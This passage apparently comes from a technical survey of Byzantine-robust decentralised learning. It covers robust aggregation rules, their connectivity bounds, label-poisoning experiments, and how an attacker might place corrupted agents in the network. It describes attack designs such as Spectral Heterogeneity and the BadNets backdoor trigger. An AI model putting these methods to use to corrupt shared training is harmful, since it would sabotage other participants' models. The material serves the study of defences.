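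With one link per agent between the groups, mu2 is 2, so b must be below 1, which rules out even one corrupted neighbour. Trimming reached a stalemate on this graph even without an attacker, and every method does when there is a third, corrupted group. The earlier finding that agents could tolerate two corrupted agents on this graph by relaying messages is consistent with this, because it limits the total number of corrupted agents and requires them to send everyone the same message. Here, an entire group is corrupted and sends different messages to A and B.

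### A limit for a class of graphs

The theorem covers the class of all graphs whose regular subgraph has at least a given mu2 and whose regular agents each have at most b corrupted neighbours. A single graph on which methods fail is enough to rule out a guarantee for the whole class, so the theorem does not imply that every method fails on every graph where 2b is at least mu2. The Two Worlds graph with a corrupted third group is one on which they do fail, so the limit of 8 applies to it directly.

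Other graphs in the class may be much safer. Because b is the largest number of corrupted neighbours at any regular agent, a network where one regular agent has eight corrupted neighbours and the rest have none has the same b as a network where every regular agent has eight. Guarantees based on other graph properties could therefore allow more corruption in particular networks. Gaucher and colleagues suggest linking mu2 to r-robustness as future work.

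Whether a network belongs to the class also depends on where the corrupted agents are. A network that satisfies the condition when they are spread out can violate it when they are concentrated, because their position changes both b and the regular subgraph.

### How earlier conditions compare

He and colleagues' original analysis of ClippedGossip gives a much stricter limit. For equal-degree graphs, Gaucher and colleagues restate it as

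c · b ≤ (mu2/mu_max) · mu2,

where c is a large constant. The extra factor mu2/mu_max, the eigenvalue ratio, is 0.64 on the Two Worlds graph but only 0.014 on the dumbbell with ten agents per group. Most of the difference on the Two Worlds graph therefore comes from the constant. With the constant in ClippedGossip's training theorem, the weight of one corrupted neighbour is almost 900 times too large. The new analysis of the same rule covers one corrupted neighbour on this graph and a corrupted share of up to 1/9 on a complete graph, where the old proof covered about 1 in 10,000.

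Wu, Chen and Ling (2023) proposed iterative outlier scissors, a rule that repeatedly discards the model farthest from the average of the remaining models. With R regular agents, its condition is 8b√R ≤ mu2, which gets stricter as the network grows. The condition requires b < 0.4 on the Two Worlds graph, so it does not allow any corrupted neighbours. On a complete graph with 100 regular agents, it allows one corrupted agent, while the condition for practical clipping allows 24.

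On the dumbbell, where mu2 is 0.17, none of these conditions holds with even one corrupted neighbour. The new condition would require b to be below 0.085 even for a rule with ρ = 1.

Practical clipping needs 4b < mu2, which leaves a gap to the general limit of 2b < mu2. *Achieving Optimal Breakdown for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024), the first version of this work, claimed that clipping at the (b + 1)-th longest difference works when 2(b + 1) < mu2. This would nearly close the gap and allow six corrupted neighbours on the Two Worlds graph. The published version clips at the 2b-th longest difference, guarantees tolerance of only three, and leaves open whether any practical rule can achieve ρ = 1.

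### Drift over repeated rounds

Corrupted neighbours can also shift the regular agents' average in each round, and later rounds do not reverse the shift. Gaucher and colleagues prove that the squared shift in one round is at most 2ρbs times the current variance, which is the mean squared distance of the regular agents from their average.

In the example with the groups at 0 and 1, suppose each agent has three corrupted neighbours that all pull upwards as hard as practical clipping allows. Eight regular neighbours pull each agent towards the other group, so an agent in the lower group has eleven pulls up, while one in the upper group has eight down and three up. With s = 1/mu_max, the average rises from 0.5 to 0.62 in the first round, and the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.36. The next rise is smaller because the clipping threshold has shrunk along with the difference. The groups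 eventually agree on 0.69, so about a third of the drift comes after the first round.

The general bound adds up such shifts as a series that shrinks with the disagreement. Writing δ for 2ρb/mu2 and q for the eigenvalue ratio, Gaucher and colleagues find that the total squared drift is at most

4δ / [q(1 − δ)²]

times the starting variance. Their proof also contains a slightly tighter form, which gives the values in the table for practical clipping on the Two Worlds graph.

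| Corrupted neighbours per agent | Largest share of the variance left after one round | Largest total squared drift, as a multiple of the starting variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0 |
| 1 | 52% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 68% | 10 |
| 3 | 84% | 69 |
| 4 | 100% | no limit |

If the multiple is above 1, many rounds of communication could leave the agents farther from their starting average than if they had never communicated, even though the first round always brings them closer. According to the paper, this essentially happens when q is no larger than δ. But the bound also allows it with one corrupted neighbour, where q is 0.64 and δ is 0.25.

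The bound is very loose, at least for the attack in the example. With three corrupted neighbours, the squared drift was 0.035, or 14 per cent of the starting variance, while the limit was 69 times the variance. A better-designed attack could do more damage, but the bound does not show that any attack can come close to the limit.

In training, the agents can run one round of robust gossip after each gradient step or several. With one round, the bound on the average squared gradient of the joint cost falls, after long training, to the order of

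ζ² / [q²(1 − δ)²],

where ζ² measures heterogeneity. This does not go to zero even when δ is zero, so it is loose for networks without corruption. With several rounds per gradient step, the proof gives an order of δζ²/[q(1 − δ)²], which does vanish without corruption. The number of rounds needed grows roughly as 1/[q(1 − δ)]. On the Two Worlds graph this factor is 2.1 with one corrupted neighbour and 6.2 with three, so the better guarantee costs about three times as much communication in the second case. Both results allow non-convex costs and assume that the agents use momentum, a running average of past gradients that reduces sampling noise.

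### Attacking the weakest division

Older attacks were mostly designed for a central server and send everyone the same false model. On a sparse graph, that model may be far from everything in a particular agent's neighbourhood and therefore easy to clip or discard. Gaucher and colleagues instead let a corrupted neighbour of agent i send

x_i + ζ_i · a_i,

where x_i is the target's own model, a_i is the direction of the attack and ζ_i is its strength (not the heterogeneity measure). A separate search for each target finds the strength that causes the largest error in the rule. This matters for a fair test of trimming, because agents simply discard a badly tuned attack and then train as if there were no corruption.

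In He and colleagues' Dissensus attack, a_i is the sum of the differences x_i − x_j over the target's regular neighbours. This direction causes the largest immediate increase in the squared differences across links, but it is chosen without regard to later steps. Dissensus pushes on each pattern of disagreement in proportion to its eigenvalue, so for equal amounts of disagreement it pushes hardest on the patterns that averaging removes fastest.

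Gaucher and colleagues' Spectral Heterogeneity attack is designed for its effect over many rounds. It pushes entirely along the eigenvector for mu2, called the Fiedler vector, whose positive and negative entries split the graph where it is most weakly connected. On the Two Worlds graph, each agent's attack direction is half the difference between its group's average and the other group's average. All the corrupted neighbours in one group push one way, and those in the other group push the opposite way.

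How much longer such a push lasts than others depends on the graph. On the dumbbell with ten agents per group and s = 1/mu_max, 87 per cent of a push between the groups remains after ten rounds of plain averaging, while pushes along all other patterns are almost gone. On the Two Worlds graph, a single round leaves 36 per cent of a push between the groups and up to 31 per cent of other pushes. The attack's advantage there probably comes less from how long the push lasts than from concentrating it on one pattern, since Dissensus spreads its push over 25.

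### What the experiments found

In their experiments, Gaucher and colleagues compared practical clipping, geometric trimming, iterative outlier scissors and ClippedGossip. For ClippedGossip, they used He and colleagues' practical threshold, which has no proof. The attacks were Dissensus, Spectral Heterogeneity, "a little is enough" and inner product manipulation.

| Task and regular subgraph | Regular agents | mu2 | Corrupted neighbours per agent | Rounds | Random seeds |
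|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, Two Worlds | 26 | 16 | up to about 15 | 100 | 6 |
| MNIST, Two Worlds | 26 | 16 | 1 to 11 | 300 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, smaller Two Worlds | 16 | 12 | 1 or 3 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Averaging, random graphs | 20 | varied | 4 | 100 | 6 |
| MNIST, random graphs | 20 | varied | 3 or 4 | 200 or 300 | 1 |

Where the table gives two values, the paper's text and its list of settings disagree. The results appear as curves without exact figures.

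In the averaging task on the Two Worlds graph, each agent held five numbers. One group started around +5 in the first number and the other around −5, with a small random spread, so about 96 per cent of the starting variance lay between the groups. This is a hard test of whether information crosses between the groups, but it does little to distinguish the two topology-based attacks, because Dissensus also starts by pushing mainly along the division between them.

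The MNIST task distinguishes the methods more clearly. Each agent drew its own random mix of digits, so the two groups' data did not differ systematically and an attack had to create the division between them. Spectral Heterogeneity disrupted ClippedGossip, trimming and outlier scissors more than Dissensus or "a little is enough" did, while practical clipping was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that connectivity is the main limit on robustness in such a simple learning task. They also report that the methods fail in the order the theory predicts. However, each curve comes from one seed.

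An earlier MNIST run, in the 2024 version, shows the difference between clipping and trimming most clearly. Gaucher and colleagues gave each of the 26 regular agents six corrupted neighbours and trained for 200 rounds with milder differences in their data. Clipping at the (b + 1)-th longest difference withstood all four attacks, although "a little is enough" slowed it at first. Trimming withstood three of them but failed to learn under Spectral Heterogeneity. The example with groups at 0 and 1 gives the same result. With b = 6, trimming leaves two pulls towards the other group and six away from it, while this clipping rule leaves eight towards it and six away. Six corrupted neighbours is three times the number at which trimming's guarantee ends, so its failure is consistent with the theory but does not show exactly where trimming breaks down.

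For CIFAR-10, with mu2 at 12, the guarantee for practical clipping holds below three corrupted neighbours and the one for trimming holds below 1.5. The uncertainty about b affects what the test can show, because one corrupted neighbour is within both guarantees and three are outside both. Gaucher and colleagues note that an attack's effect on the training loss did not always carry over to test accuracy, especially for Dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity.

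To test the role of mu2 directly, the researchers randomly linked each pair of 20 regular agents with a probability that they raised in 12 steps from about 0.25 to 1, and plotted the error against the resulting mu2. With four corrupted neighbours, practical clipping has a guarantee only when mu2 exceeds 16, and no guarantee based on mu2 is possible at 8 or below. With three, these thresholds fall to 12 and 6. For trimming to have a guarantee, mu2 would have to exceed 32 with four corrupted neighbours or 24 with three, which is impossible here because mu2 is only 20 even when all 20 agents are linked to each other.

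All these experiments fix the regular subgraph first and then attach the corrupted agents, which guarantees the chosen connectivity. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) argues that it is more realistic to generate the whole network at random, in which case the regular subgraph may not be connected enough for the theory to apply. It also points out that if attackers can choose their positions, agents have to set b to the total number of corrupted agents, which greatly reduces performance because they then clip many more neighbours. In the three-group network of the impossibility proof, agents would have to set b to 13 instead of 8. Practical clipping would then use the 26th longest of an agent's 28 differences as its threshold, so the agent would take in almost nothing from its neighbours.

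## Ten agents, one with flipped labels: three graphs compared

The defences in the last three sections assume that a corrupted agent may send anything, and on a sparse graph they can exclude regular agents whose data differ from their neighbours'. This drawback is easier to accept when the corrupted agent is Byzantine than when it follows the protocol but has wrong labels. Peng and colleagues compared robust rules with plain averaging in a network of ten agents, one of which flips its labels. They found that the better choice depends on the graph and on how much the agents' data differ.

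The same team had already made this comparison for federated learning with a central server in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024). They proved that if the agents' data differ enough, no rule can achieve an error of lower order than the plain average's. The journal version (2025) describes robust aggregators as too conservative for such attacks. Because a server receives messages from every agent, local and global contamination rates do not differ in that setting.

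### The three graphs

The two-castle graph has two groups of five agents, and each agent is linked to every other agent except one in the other group. In the line graph, the ten agents form a row with the poisoned agent somewhere inside it. In the fan graph, the nine regular agents form a line, and the poisoned agent is a hub linked to all of them.

| Graph | mu2 | Regular subgraph | mu2 of regular subgraph | Global contamination rate | Local contamination rate |
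|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | 8 | nine agents, nearly complete | 7 | 1/10 | 1/9 |
| Line | 0.10 | two separate lines | 0 | 1/10 | 1/3 or more |
| Fan | 1.12 | a line of nine | 0.12 | 1/10 | 1/3 |

On the two-castle graph, a neighbour of the poisoned agent has nine agents in its neighbourhood, including itself, so the poisoned share is 1/9. On the fan, the poisoned hub makes up 1/4 of the neighbourhood for the seven inner agents and 1/3 for the two at the ends. The local contamination rate is the largest share in any neighbourhood, so it is 1/3 on the fan. It is also 1/3 on the line, unless the poisoned agent sits next to an end, in which case it makes up half of the end agent's neighbourhood and the rate is 1/2.

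The fan's regular agents depend on the hub for most of their connectivity. The whole graph has an algebraic connectivity of 1.12, but a defence that ignores the hub leaves the regular agents with about a tenth of that. On the line, ignoring the corrupted agent splits the regular agents into two groups that cannot exchange anything.

### The average a robust rule should imitate

A robust rule has no fixed mixing matrix, because the models it discards depend on what it receives. To analyse such rules anyway, Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, compare each rule with a fixed weighted average that it should imitate. The weights form the virtual mixing matrix M. It has one row per regular agent, with positive weights only on that agent and its regular neighbours, and each row sums to one. The virtual average at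 agent i is therefore

v_i = Σ_j M_ij x_j, summed over i and its regular neighbours.

Whatever the corrupted neighbours send, the distance from the rule's output to v_i must be at most κ times the distance from v_i to the farthest regular model in the neighbourhood. (The papers call κ the contraction constant and write it as ρ.) If κ is zero, training proceeds as if the regular agents were alone on the regular subgraph and averaged with M, as *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out.

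Wu and colleagues look for rules with a small κ and a doubly stochastic M. Many rules from server-based learning do not have a small κ. For example, on a two-castle graph with three regular agents per group, the median causes the same stalemate as trimming did earlier, because three of the five models each agent compares come from its own group.

Their own rule is iterative outlier scissors (IOS), which Gaucher and colleagues used for comparison in the previous section. An agent that expects up to q corrupted neighbours proceeds as follows:

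1. It computes the weighted mean of its own and all received models, with Metropolis-Hastings weights.
2. It discards the received model that is farthest from this mean. It always keeps its own.
3. It recomputes the mean without the discarded model and repeats the second step until it has discarded q models.
4. It returns the weighted mean of the rest, with the weights scaled up to sum to one.

In the virtual matrix for IOS, each regular agent adds the weight of its corrupted neighbours to its own weight. Every link between two regular agents keeps the same weight in both directions, so the matrix is doubly stochastic. FABA, an older server-based rule, also repeatedly removes the farthest model but gives all models equal weight. Its virtual matrix is usually only row-stochastic, and robust rules in general guarantee no more than that, according to *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free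 and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025).

Unequal influence then distorts the joint problem, as it did for equal-weight averaging on the star, though the distortion can be small. Wu and colleagues built an irregular "octopus" graph of ten regular and two Byzantine agents to show the effect. When the Byzantine agents did not attack, IOS reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST and FABA reached 89.3 per cent.

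Peng and colleagues list how κ grows with the local contamination rate, written δ here:

| Rule | Order of κ | Virtual mixing matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | δ/(1 − 2δ) | row-stochastic |
| FABA | δ/(1 − 3δ) | row-stochastic |
| Centred clipping | √δ | row-stochastic |
| ClippedGossip | √(δ(1 − δ)) | doubly stochastic |
| IOS | δ/(1 − 3δ) | doubly stochastic |

He and colleagues developed ClippedGossip from centred clipping, a server-based rule. The constants for the two clipping rules hold only if the threshold falls to zero when the regular models agree, as it does in He and colleagues' proof. With a fixed threshold, neither rule has a finite κ, and the previous section showed that a fixed threshold also fails Gaucher and colleagues' condition. For FABA and IOS, the expression becomes infinite at a rate of 1/3, which is the fan's rate.

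### How a defence loses regular agents

With such a rule, Peng and colleagues prove that the squared joint gradient at the regular agents' average falls, after long training, to the order of

[κ²/(1 − Λ − 4κ)² + β²] · ξ².

Here ξ is the largest distance between a regular agent's gradient and the joint gradient. β measures how unequal the regular agents' influence is under M, and is zero if M is doubly stochastic. Λ measures how far one round of virtual averaging is from complete agreement, so it is smaller when the regular agents are more densely connected. The theorem requires Λ < 1 and κ < (1 − Λ)/4. If κ and Λ are both small, the error of IOS is of the order of the squared local contamination rate times ξ².

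The factor ξ² appears because a defence does harm by discarding regular agents, and that harm is small if those agents have the same data as the rest. The fan shows how much harm this can do when their data differ. Suppose each agent has a one-parameter cost function with curvature 1. The second, fifth and eighth agents on the line have their minimum at 1 and the other six at 0, so the joint minimum is 1/3. The hub's false data give it a minimum at −1. All agents start at 0 and use the trimmed mean, which here discards the highest and lowest values in each neighbourhood.

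After the first local step, the three minority agents hold η, the hub holds −η and the others hold 0. Every neighbourhood on the line contains exactly one minority agent, counting the agent at its centre. Each regular agent therefore discards η as the highest value and −η as the lowest, and returns to 0. The hub averages a slightly larger set and ends a little above 0, but its next local step takes it below 0 again. This repeats every round, so the regular agents stay at 0. The defence has removed the influence of the hub and of a third of the regular agents, which is the local contamination rate.

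With the weighted mean and shrinking steps, all ten agents approach the average of their minima, (3 − 1)/10 = 0.2. The false data therefore move the result 0.13 from the joint minimum, whereas defending against them with the trimmed mean moves it 0.33.

The corresponding example on the two-castle graph has one minority agent instead of three, and its joint minimum is 1/9. The trimmed mean again keeps every agent at 0. The weighted mean also ends at 0, because the minima at 1 and −1 cancel, so the two rules do equally badly.

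Peng and colleagues use a similar argument to prove a general lower bound. The bound applies to rules that return the regular models' shared value whenever all the regular models an agent receives are equal and form a majority. The trimmed mean, FABA and a variant of IOS that may also discard the agent's own model have this property, but the clipping rules do not.

The illustration has four regular agents and four poisoned agents. Each regular agent is linked to the other three and to two of the poisoned agents. Each agent has one training example, labelled 1 or 2. In the first case, the regular agents have label 1 and the poisoned agents have label 2. In the second, two regular agents with no poisoned neighbour in common have label 2, and all the other agents have label 1.

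A regular agent sees the same thing in both cases: four models trained on label 1 and two trained on label 2, its own included. The rule must follow label 1 in the first case, so it also does so in the second, where it ignores half of the regular agents. Since the joint solutions differ, the answer must be wrong in at least one case. In that case the squared gradient is at least

δ_local² · min(A, ξ)²/8,

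where δ_local is the local contamination rate and A, as before, limits the distance between a poisoned agent's gradient and the joint gradient.

### Why the weighted mean's final error does not depend on the graph

The proof for the weighted mean starts from the cancellation used earlier for one corrupted agent. When the weights are doubly stochastic, only the gradients move the mean of all ten models, and in each round they move it by the step size times their average.

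That average contains nine-tenths of the regular agents' joint gradient and one-tenth of the poisoned agent's gradient. It differs from the joint gradient by one-tenth of the gap between the two. In general, with δ_global as the global contamination rate, the difference is

δ_global · (average poisoned gradient − joint gradient),

and its length is at most δ_global · A. No term in this calculation depends on who is linked to whom.

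The graph enters only because the agents compute their gradients at their own models instead of at the common mean. Peng and colleagues bound this effect through the spectral gap of the whole network, written g here. With a constant step size of 1/√K over K rounds, the squared disagreement is at most of the order of

((1 − g)/g)² / K,

so it vanishes as training gets longer. The starting error also fades, in proportion to 1/√K. What remains of the average squared gradient is at most 4 · δ_global² · A².

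In this proof, the poisoned agent helps the regular agents because it still averages correctly and so passes on its neighbours' models. The relevant connectivity is therefore that of the whole network. On the line, the weighted mean lets the two halves of the regular subgraph learn from each other through the poisoned agent.

Peng and colleagues also show that this limit has the right order. If A and ξ are of the same order, no general bound for the weighted mean can be smaller than a constant times δ_global² · ξ². This lower bound comes from an example in their server-based work, which uses a complete graph.

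### Putting the two errors side by side

The robust rules' error is of the order of δ_local² · ξ² at best, and the weighted mean's is of the order of δ_global² · A². How A compares with ξ depends on the data. When the agents have identical data, ξ is close to zero, but false labels still produce false gradients, so a robust rule should have the smaller error on any of the three graphs. When their data are sufficiently different, A and ξ have the same order, as Peng and colleagues proved for softmax regression in their server-based paper. They also measured both during training on the two-castle graph, where ξ rose as the data became more different and reached the order of A when no two agents shared a class.

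Ignoring constants, if A equals ξ, the squared ratio of the two rates makes the robust rules' error (10/9)², or about 1.2, times the weighted mean's on the two-castle graph and (10/3)², or about 11, times on the fan. For the weighted mean to have the lower error, ξ must exceed 0.9 · A on the two-castle graph but only 0.3 · A on the fan.

The constants could easily reverse the first of these predictions. In the proofs, the weighted mean's upper limit has a factor of 4 and the robust rules' lower limit has a factor of 1/8, a 32-fold difference. The theorems would therefore guarantee the prediction only if the local contamination rate were more than 5.7 times the global one, and on the fan it is 3.3 times as high.

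The lower bound also applies only to graphs that Peng and colleagues constructed for the purpose, in which all regular agents are linked to one another. Each neighbourhood contains all the regular agents but not necessarily all the poisoned ones, so the local contamination rate cannot exceed the global one. In the eight-agent illustration, the local rate is 1/3 and the global rate is 1/2. The bound therefore does not cover any graph where comparing the two rates favours the weighted mean. The fan is such a graph, and the example there partly addresses this omission because the trimmed mean loses a share of the regular agents equal to the local rate.

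### When the robust guarantee applies

The requirement that Λ stay below 1 sounds like a condition on connectivity, but it is much stricter. To find Λ, take a regular agent, add up the absolute differences between its virtual weights and the regular agents' long-run influences, and choose the agent for which this total is largest. If M is doubly stochastic, every influence is 1/R, where R is the number of regular agents. An agent with k agents in its regular neighbourhood, itself included, gives the other R − k agents a weight of zero instead of 1/R. The weight missing there must appear as an excess within the neighbourhood, so

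Λ ≥ 2(1 − k/R).

For Λ to be below 1, every regular agent must therefore have more than half of all regular agents in its neighbourhood. In a network of 100 regular agents, each needs at least 50 regular neighbours. The condition excludes sparse graphs of that size even if they have no bottlenecks.

With the virtual matrix for IOS, Λ is 0.22 on the two-castle graph and 1.56 on the fan. On the line it is at least 1, because the regular subgraph is disconnected. One of its two parts must hold at least half of the total influence, and the agents in the other part give no weight to agents in that part.

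Agents on a connected graph can still reach agreement when Λ is above 1. Plain averaging brings nine regular agents on a line to agreement, though slowly, with the same weights that give a Λ of 1.56. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires every round to reduce the largest distance from the influence-weighted average, and on a sparse graph that can take several rounds. The fan's poor results therefore need another explanation, such as the high local contamination rate.

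The earlier theorem by Wu and colleagues measures connectivity through eigenvalues, so in principle it allows a connected line. But it contains a factor of √R that Peng and colleagues removed, and on the fan it would require κ to be below 0.0025. The κ of IOS is at least 1/3 there, because an agent at the end of the line can discard its only regular neighbour. If that neighbour holds 1 while the agent and the hub hold 0, the agent returns 0, although its virtual average is 1/4.

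Even on the two-castle graph, where Λ is small, IOS does not meet the newer theorem's requirement that κ be below 0.19. Wu and colleagues prove an upper limit of 2 for IOS, and the actual constant is smaller but still above 0.19. Suppose an agent and one of its regular neighbours hold −1, six other regular neighbours hold 0.5 and the poisoned neighbour sends 1.5. The mean of all nine is 0.28, so the regular neighbour at −1 is slightly farther away than the poisoned one, and IOS discards it. The output is 0.44, while the virtual average is 0. No regular model is farther than 1 from that average, so κ is at least 0.44.

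With this virtual matrix, the upper bound for IOS does not hold on any of the three graphs. Wu and colleagues note that the choice of matrix is not unique, so a different one might give a smaller constant. Until someone finds such a matrix, the theory is a better guide to whether errors should rise or fall with the local contamination rate than to how well IOS will perform on any of these graphs.

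### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100

Peng and colleagues trained softmax regression on MNIST and trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They gave the agents identical mixes of classes, mildly different random mixes, or no classes in common. In the last case, each agent had one digit class from MNIST or ten classes from CIFAR-100.

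Besides the five rules in the table of constants, they tested RFA, a version of the geometric median, and LFighter, which groups gradients into clusters to filter out flipped labels. The baseline was the weighted mean without an attack. They plotted accuracies as curves without giving exact figures, but describe the rankings as follows:

| Graph | Identical data | Mildly different data | No class in common |
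|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | all rules close to the baseline | FABA and IOS best | most rules lose accuracy, weighted mean among the best |
| Line | all rules close to the baseline | every rule loses accuracy | weighted mean best, with severe drops for the trimmed mean, FABA, IOS, RFA and LFighter |
| Fan | robust rules such as IOS ahead of the weighted mean | robust rules begin to lose accuracy | weighted mean best, with severe drops for the trimmed mean, FABA and IOS |

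How the classes are distributed among agents matters as much as the graph. As in the earlier stalemate between two groups, the split on the line does little harm when both parts have the same mix of classes. When no two agents share a class, each part can learn about the other's classes only through the poisoned agent, so a rule that discards that agent's model prevents this learning.

Centred clipping and ClippedGossip are not listed among the rules that dropped severely on the line, which fits this explanation. They reduce the poisoned agent's influence but do not remove it, so some of the information it relays from the other side still gets through. Peng and colleagues attribute the line's results to the failed condition on Λ, but that condition fails for every robust rule there, so it cannot explain why some rules dropped more than others.

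The attack is also less harmful than it might seem when the agents have no class in common. On MNIST, the poisoned agent holds all the training images of one digit, so no regular agent has correctly labelled examples of it. Even a model trained with a perfect defence would misclassify that digit and could not score much above 90 per cent on a test set with all ten digits. With the weighted mean, the model learns a false label for the same digit, which lowers its accuracy little further. A robust rule that also discards a regular agent can cause the model to misclassify a second digit. When the agents have identical data, the false labels contradict correct ones for the same digits at every other agent.

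This limits what the accuracies can show about attacks in general, but it does not undermine the comparison of learning errors. The weighted mean would face a harder test if the poisoned agent shared some classes with one regular agent and the data otherwise differed strongly across the network. All the reported runs use the same fixed reversal of labels, although Peng and colleagues' published code also has an option for dynamic label flipping.

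The theorems assume exact gradients and a small constant step size, but the researchers used steps that shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the round number, and trained the neural networks on random batches of 32 images. They expect the same pattern with sampling noise but leave the proof to future work.

### Larger networks and more poisoned agents

In a supplement, Peng and colleagues trained ResNet34, a deeper network, on Tiny-ImageNet, again on the two-castle graph. The weighted mean did worse than the robust rules when the agents had identical or mildly different data. When the agents had no class in common, it came second, slightly behind RFA. The weighted mean's loss on shared classes was clearer than on CIFAR-100, and it agrees with the theory, since a small ξ favours the robust rules.

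They then varied the number of poisoned agents among the ten from one to three. Both contamination rates rise in proportion to this number. If some regular agent is a neighbour of all the poisoned agents, the local rate stays at 10/9 of the global rate, and the predicted factor stays at 1.2. In another series, they kept one poisoned agent and increased the network to 20 and 30 agents. If each agent is still linked to all but one of the others, the local rate at 30 agents is 1/29 against a global rate of 1/30, and the predicted factor falls to 1.07.

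The weighted mean outperformed most robust rules and stayed among the top three in all these runs, which used data with no class in common. The predicted differences are so small that ranking first or third provides little evidence about the theory. The line and the fan are better tests because their structure makes the robust rules vulnerable, but the supplement's larger runs use only the two-castle graph. This work therefore doesn't test whether the weighted mean's advantage on a fan persists with hundreds of agents.

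### How far topology independence goes

The weighted mean's final error bound is the same on all three graphs, but the number of rounds needed to reach it differs. The table gives the spectral gap g of each whole network under Metropolis-Hastings weights, and the factor ((1 − g)/g)² from the bound on disagreement. The last column gives the number of rounds after which the theorem starts to apply, if the gradients change at most as fast as the models do.

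| Graph | Spectral gap g | ((1 − g)/g)² | Rounds required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | 0.89 | 0.016 | 1 |
| Fan | 0.13 | 45 | 1,100 |
| Line | 0.033 | 880 | 21,000 |

A worst-case proof guarantees that these numbers are sufficient, but training may do well much earlier. They still show that only the error remaining after enough rounds is independent of the graph, so training that stops after a fixed number of rounds can perform differently on different graphs.

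The result also holds only if the weights are doubly stochastic. If each agent on the fan weighted itself and its neighbours equally, the hub's long-run influence would be 10/44, or 23 per cent, instead of 10 per cent. On the two-castle graph it would stay at 10 per cent, since all agents there have the same number of links. Metropolis-Hastings weights keep the hub's influence at 10 per cent on the fan too, as long as the hub follows the protocol.

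Third, A must be finite and not much larger than ξ. For softmax regression, this holds because a false label has only a limited effect on the gradient. For neural networks, Peng and colleagues rely on measurements from their own training runs. If inputs are falsified, A is no longer bounded and the guarantee no longer holds.

The result may not hold for other forms of decentralised learning. In gossip learning, agents pass models or updates directly to one another without a coordinator. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* reports that resilience to poisoning in this setting depends on the topology, the distribution of the corrupted agents and churn (agents leaving and joining). The theorem covers a fixed set of agents that all average in every round with the same doubly stochastic matrix, so this finding need not contradict it.

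The weighted mean does well on the line and the fan because the poisoned agent keeps averaging and honestly sends what it computes, which passes on other agents' models. A Byzantine agent in the same position could block or overwrite everything that passes through it. Wu and colleagues tested a two-castle graph with ten regular agents and two Byzantine agents that could send arbitrary messages. Each regular agent had images of a different MNIST digit, so an agent training alone would score 10 per cent.

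| Messages from the Byzantine agents | Weighted mean | IOS |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Regular neighbours' average plus random noise | 15.8% | 91.7% |
| Regular neighbours' average with its sign reversed | 49.0% | 91.7% |
| Models that cancel the regular neighbours' influence | 10.0% | 91.6% |
| Copies of a regular neighbour's model | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| "A little is enough" | 91.1% | 82.8% |

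On the best connected of the three kinds of graph, the weighted mean collapsed under three of the five attacks. Under the other two attacks, the false models looked much like regular ones, and IOS lost more by discarding regular models than the weighted mean lost by accepting false ones. An operator who can rule out anything worse than false labels could therefore benefit from using the weighted mean, but it offers no guarantee otherwise.

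## Which agents are corrupted: attacker placement in larger networks

In the fan graph of the previous section, the poisoned agent was the hub, and a defence that ignored it left the regular agents with an algebraic connectivity of 0.12. If the same attack had poisoned the agent at one end of the line instead, the regular agents would have kept the hub and a connectivity of 1.15. Larger networks offer an attacker many more positions, yet most published tests of defences use positions that are random or fixed in advance.

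Gabrielli and Tolomei study an attacker who knows the graph and chooses a fixed number of agents to corrupt before training starts. Trying every selection would take far too many training runs, so they derive a score they can compute from the mixing matrix alone.

### A score for a placement

Suppose each corrupted agent adds a disturbance of size α, always in the same direction, to every model it sends. An agent's drift is the difference between its model and the one it would have had in the same run without the attack. If the gradient steps do not react to the drift, each round mixes the old drift and a fresh disturbance together:

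new drift = W · (old drift + α c),

where the vector c has a 1 for every corrupted agent and a 0 for every regular one. The drift starts at zero, so after T rounds it is

α (W + W² + … + W^T) c.

The entry (W^t)_ik is the share of a disturbance at agent k that has reached agent i after t rounds. Dividing by α and averaging over the R regular agents gives the score:

score = (1/R) Σ_t Σ_i Σ_k (W^t)_ik,

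with t running from 1 to T, i over the regular agents and k over the corrupted ones. It is the total weight that flows from corrupted agents to the average regular agent during training.

In a line of five agents with Metropolis-Hastings weights, every link has weight 1/3, so each end agent gives itself 2/3 and each of the others gives itself 1/3. If an end agent is corrupted, only its one neighbour receives anything from it in the first round, and the score is (1/3)/4 = 1/12. A corrupted centre agent reaches two neighbours, so the score is (2/3)/4 = 1/6.

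| Rounds | Corrupted end agent | Corrupted second agent | Corrupted centre | Centre's lead over the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 60% |
| 10 | 1.46 | 1.81 | 1.90 | 30% |
| 30 | 5.31 | 5.75 | 5.90 | 11% |
| 100 | 19.30 | 19.75 | 19.90 | 3% |

In the long run, a corrupted agent adds the same amount, 1/5 per round, wherever it is placed, because doubly stochastic weights eventually spread any disturbance evenly. An agent at the centre gains an early lead of 0.6 in total, equal to three rounds at that rate. This lead matters a lot over ten rounds of training but very little over a hundred.

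The attacker's position can matter permanently if training removes some of the drift. With the quadratic costs of the earlier ten-agent example, each local step shrinks an agent's drift by a fraction η, the step size. On the line of five with η = 0.1, the centre's lead over the end then settles at 23 per cent instead of vanishing. If each step removed half the drift, the lead would settle at 65 per cent, because most of a disturbance would fade before it travelled far.

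### How a backdoor spreads

Backdoors fade in this way. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes an otherwise normal model return the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger. In BadNets, the attack that Gabrielli and Tolomei use, each corrupted agent stamps a white 3 × 3 square on a fifth of its training images, labels them 0, and then trains as usual. The success rate is the share of stamped test images, excluding real zeros, that regular agents classify as 0.

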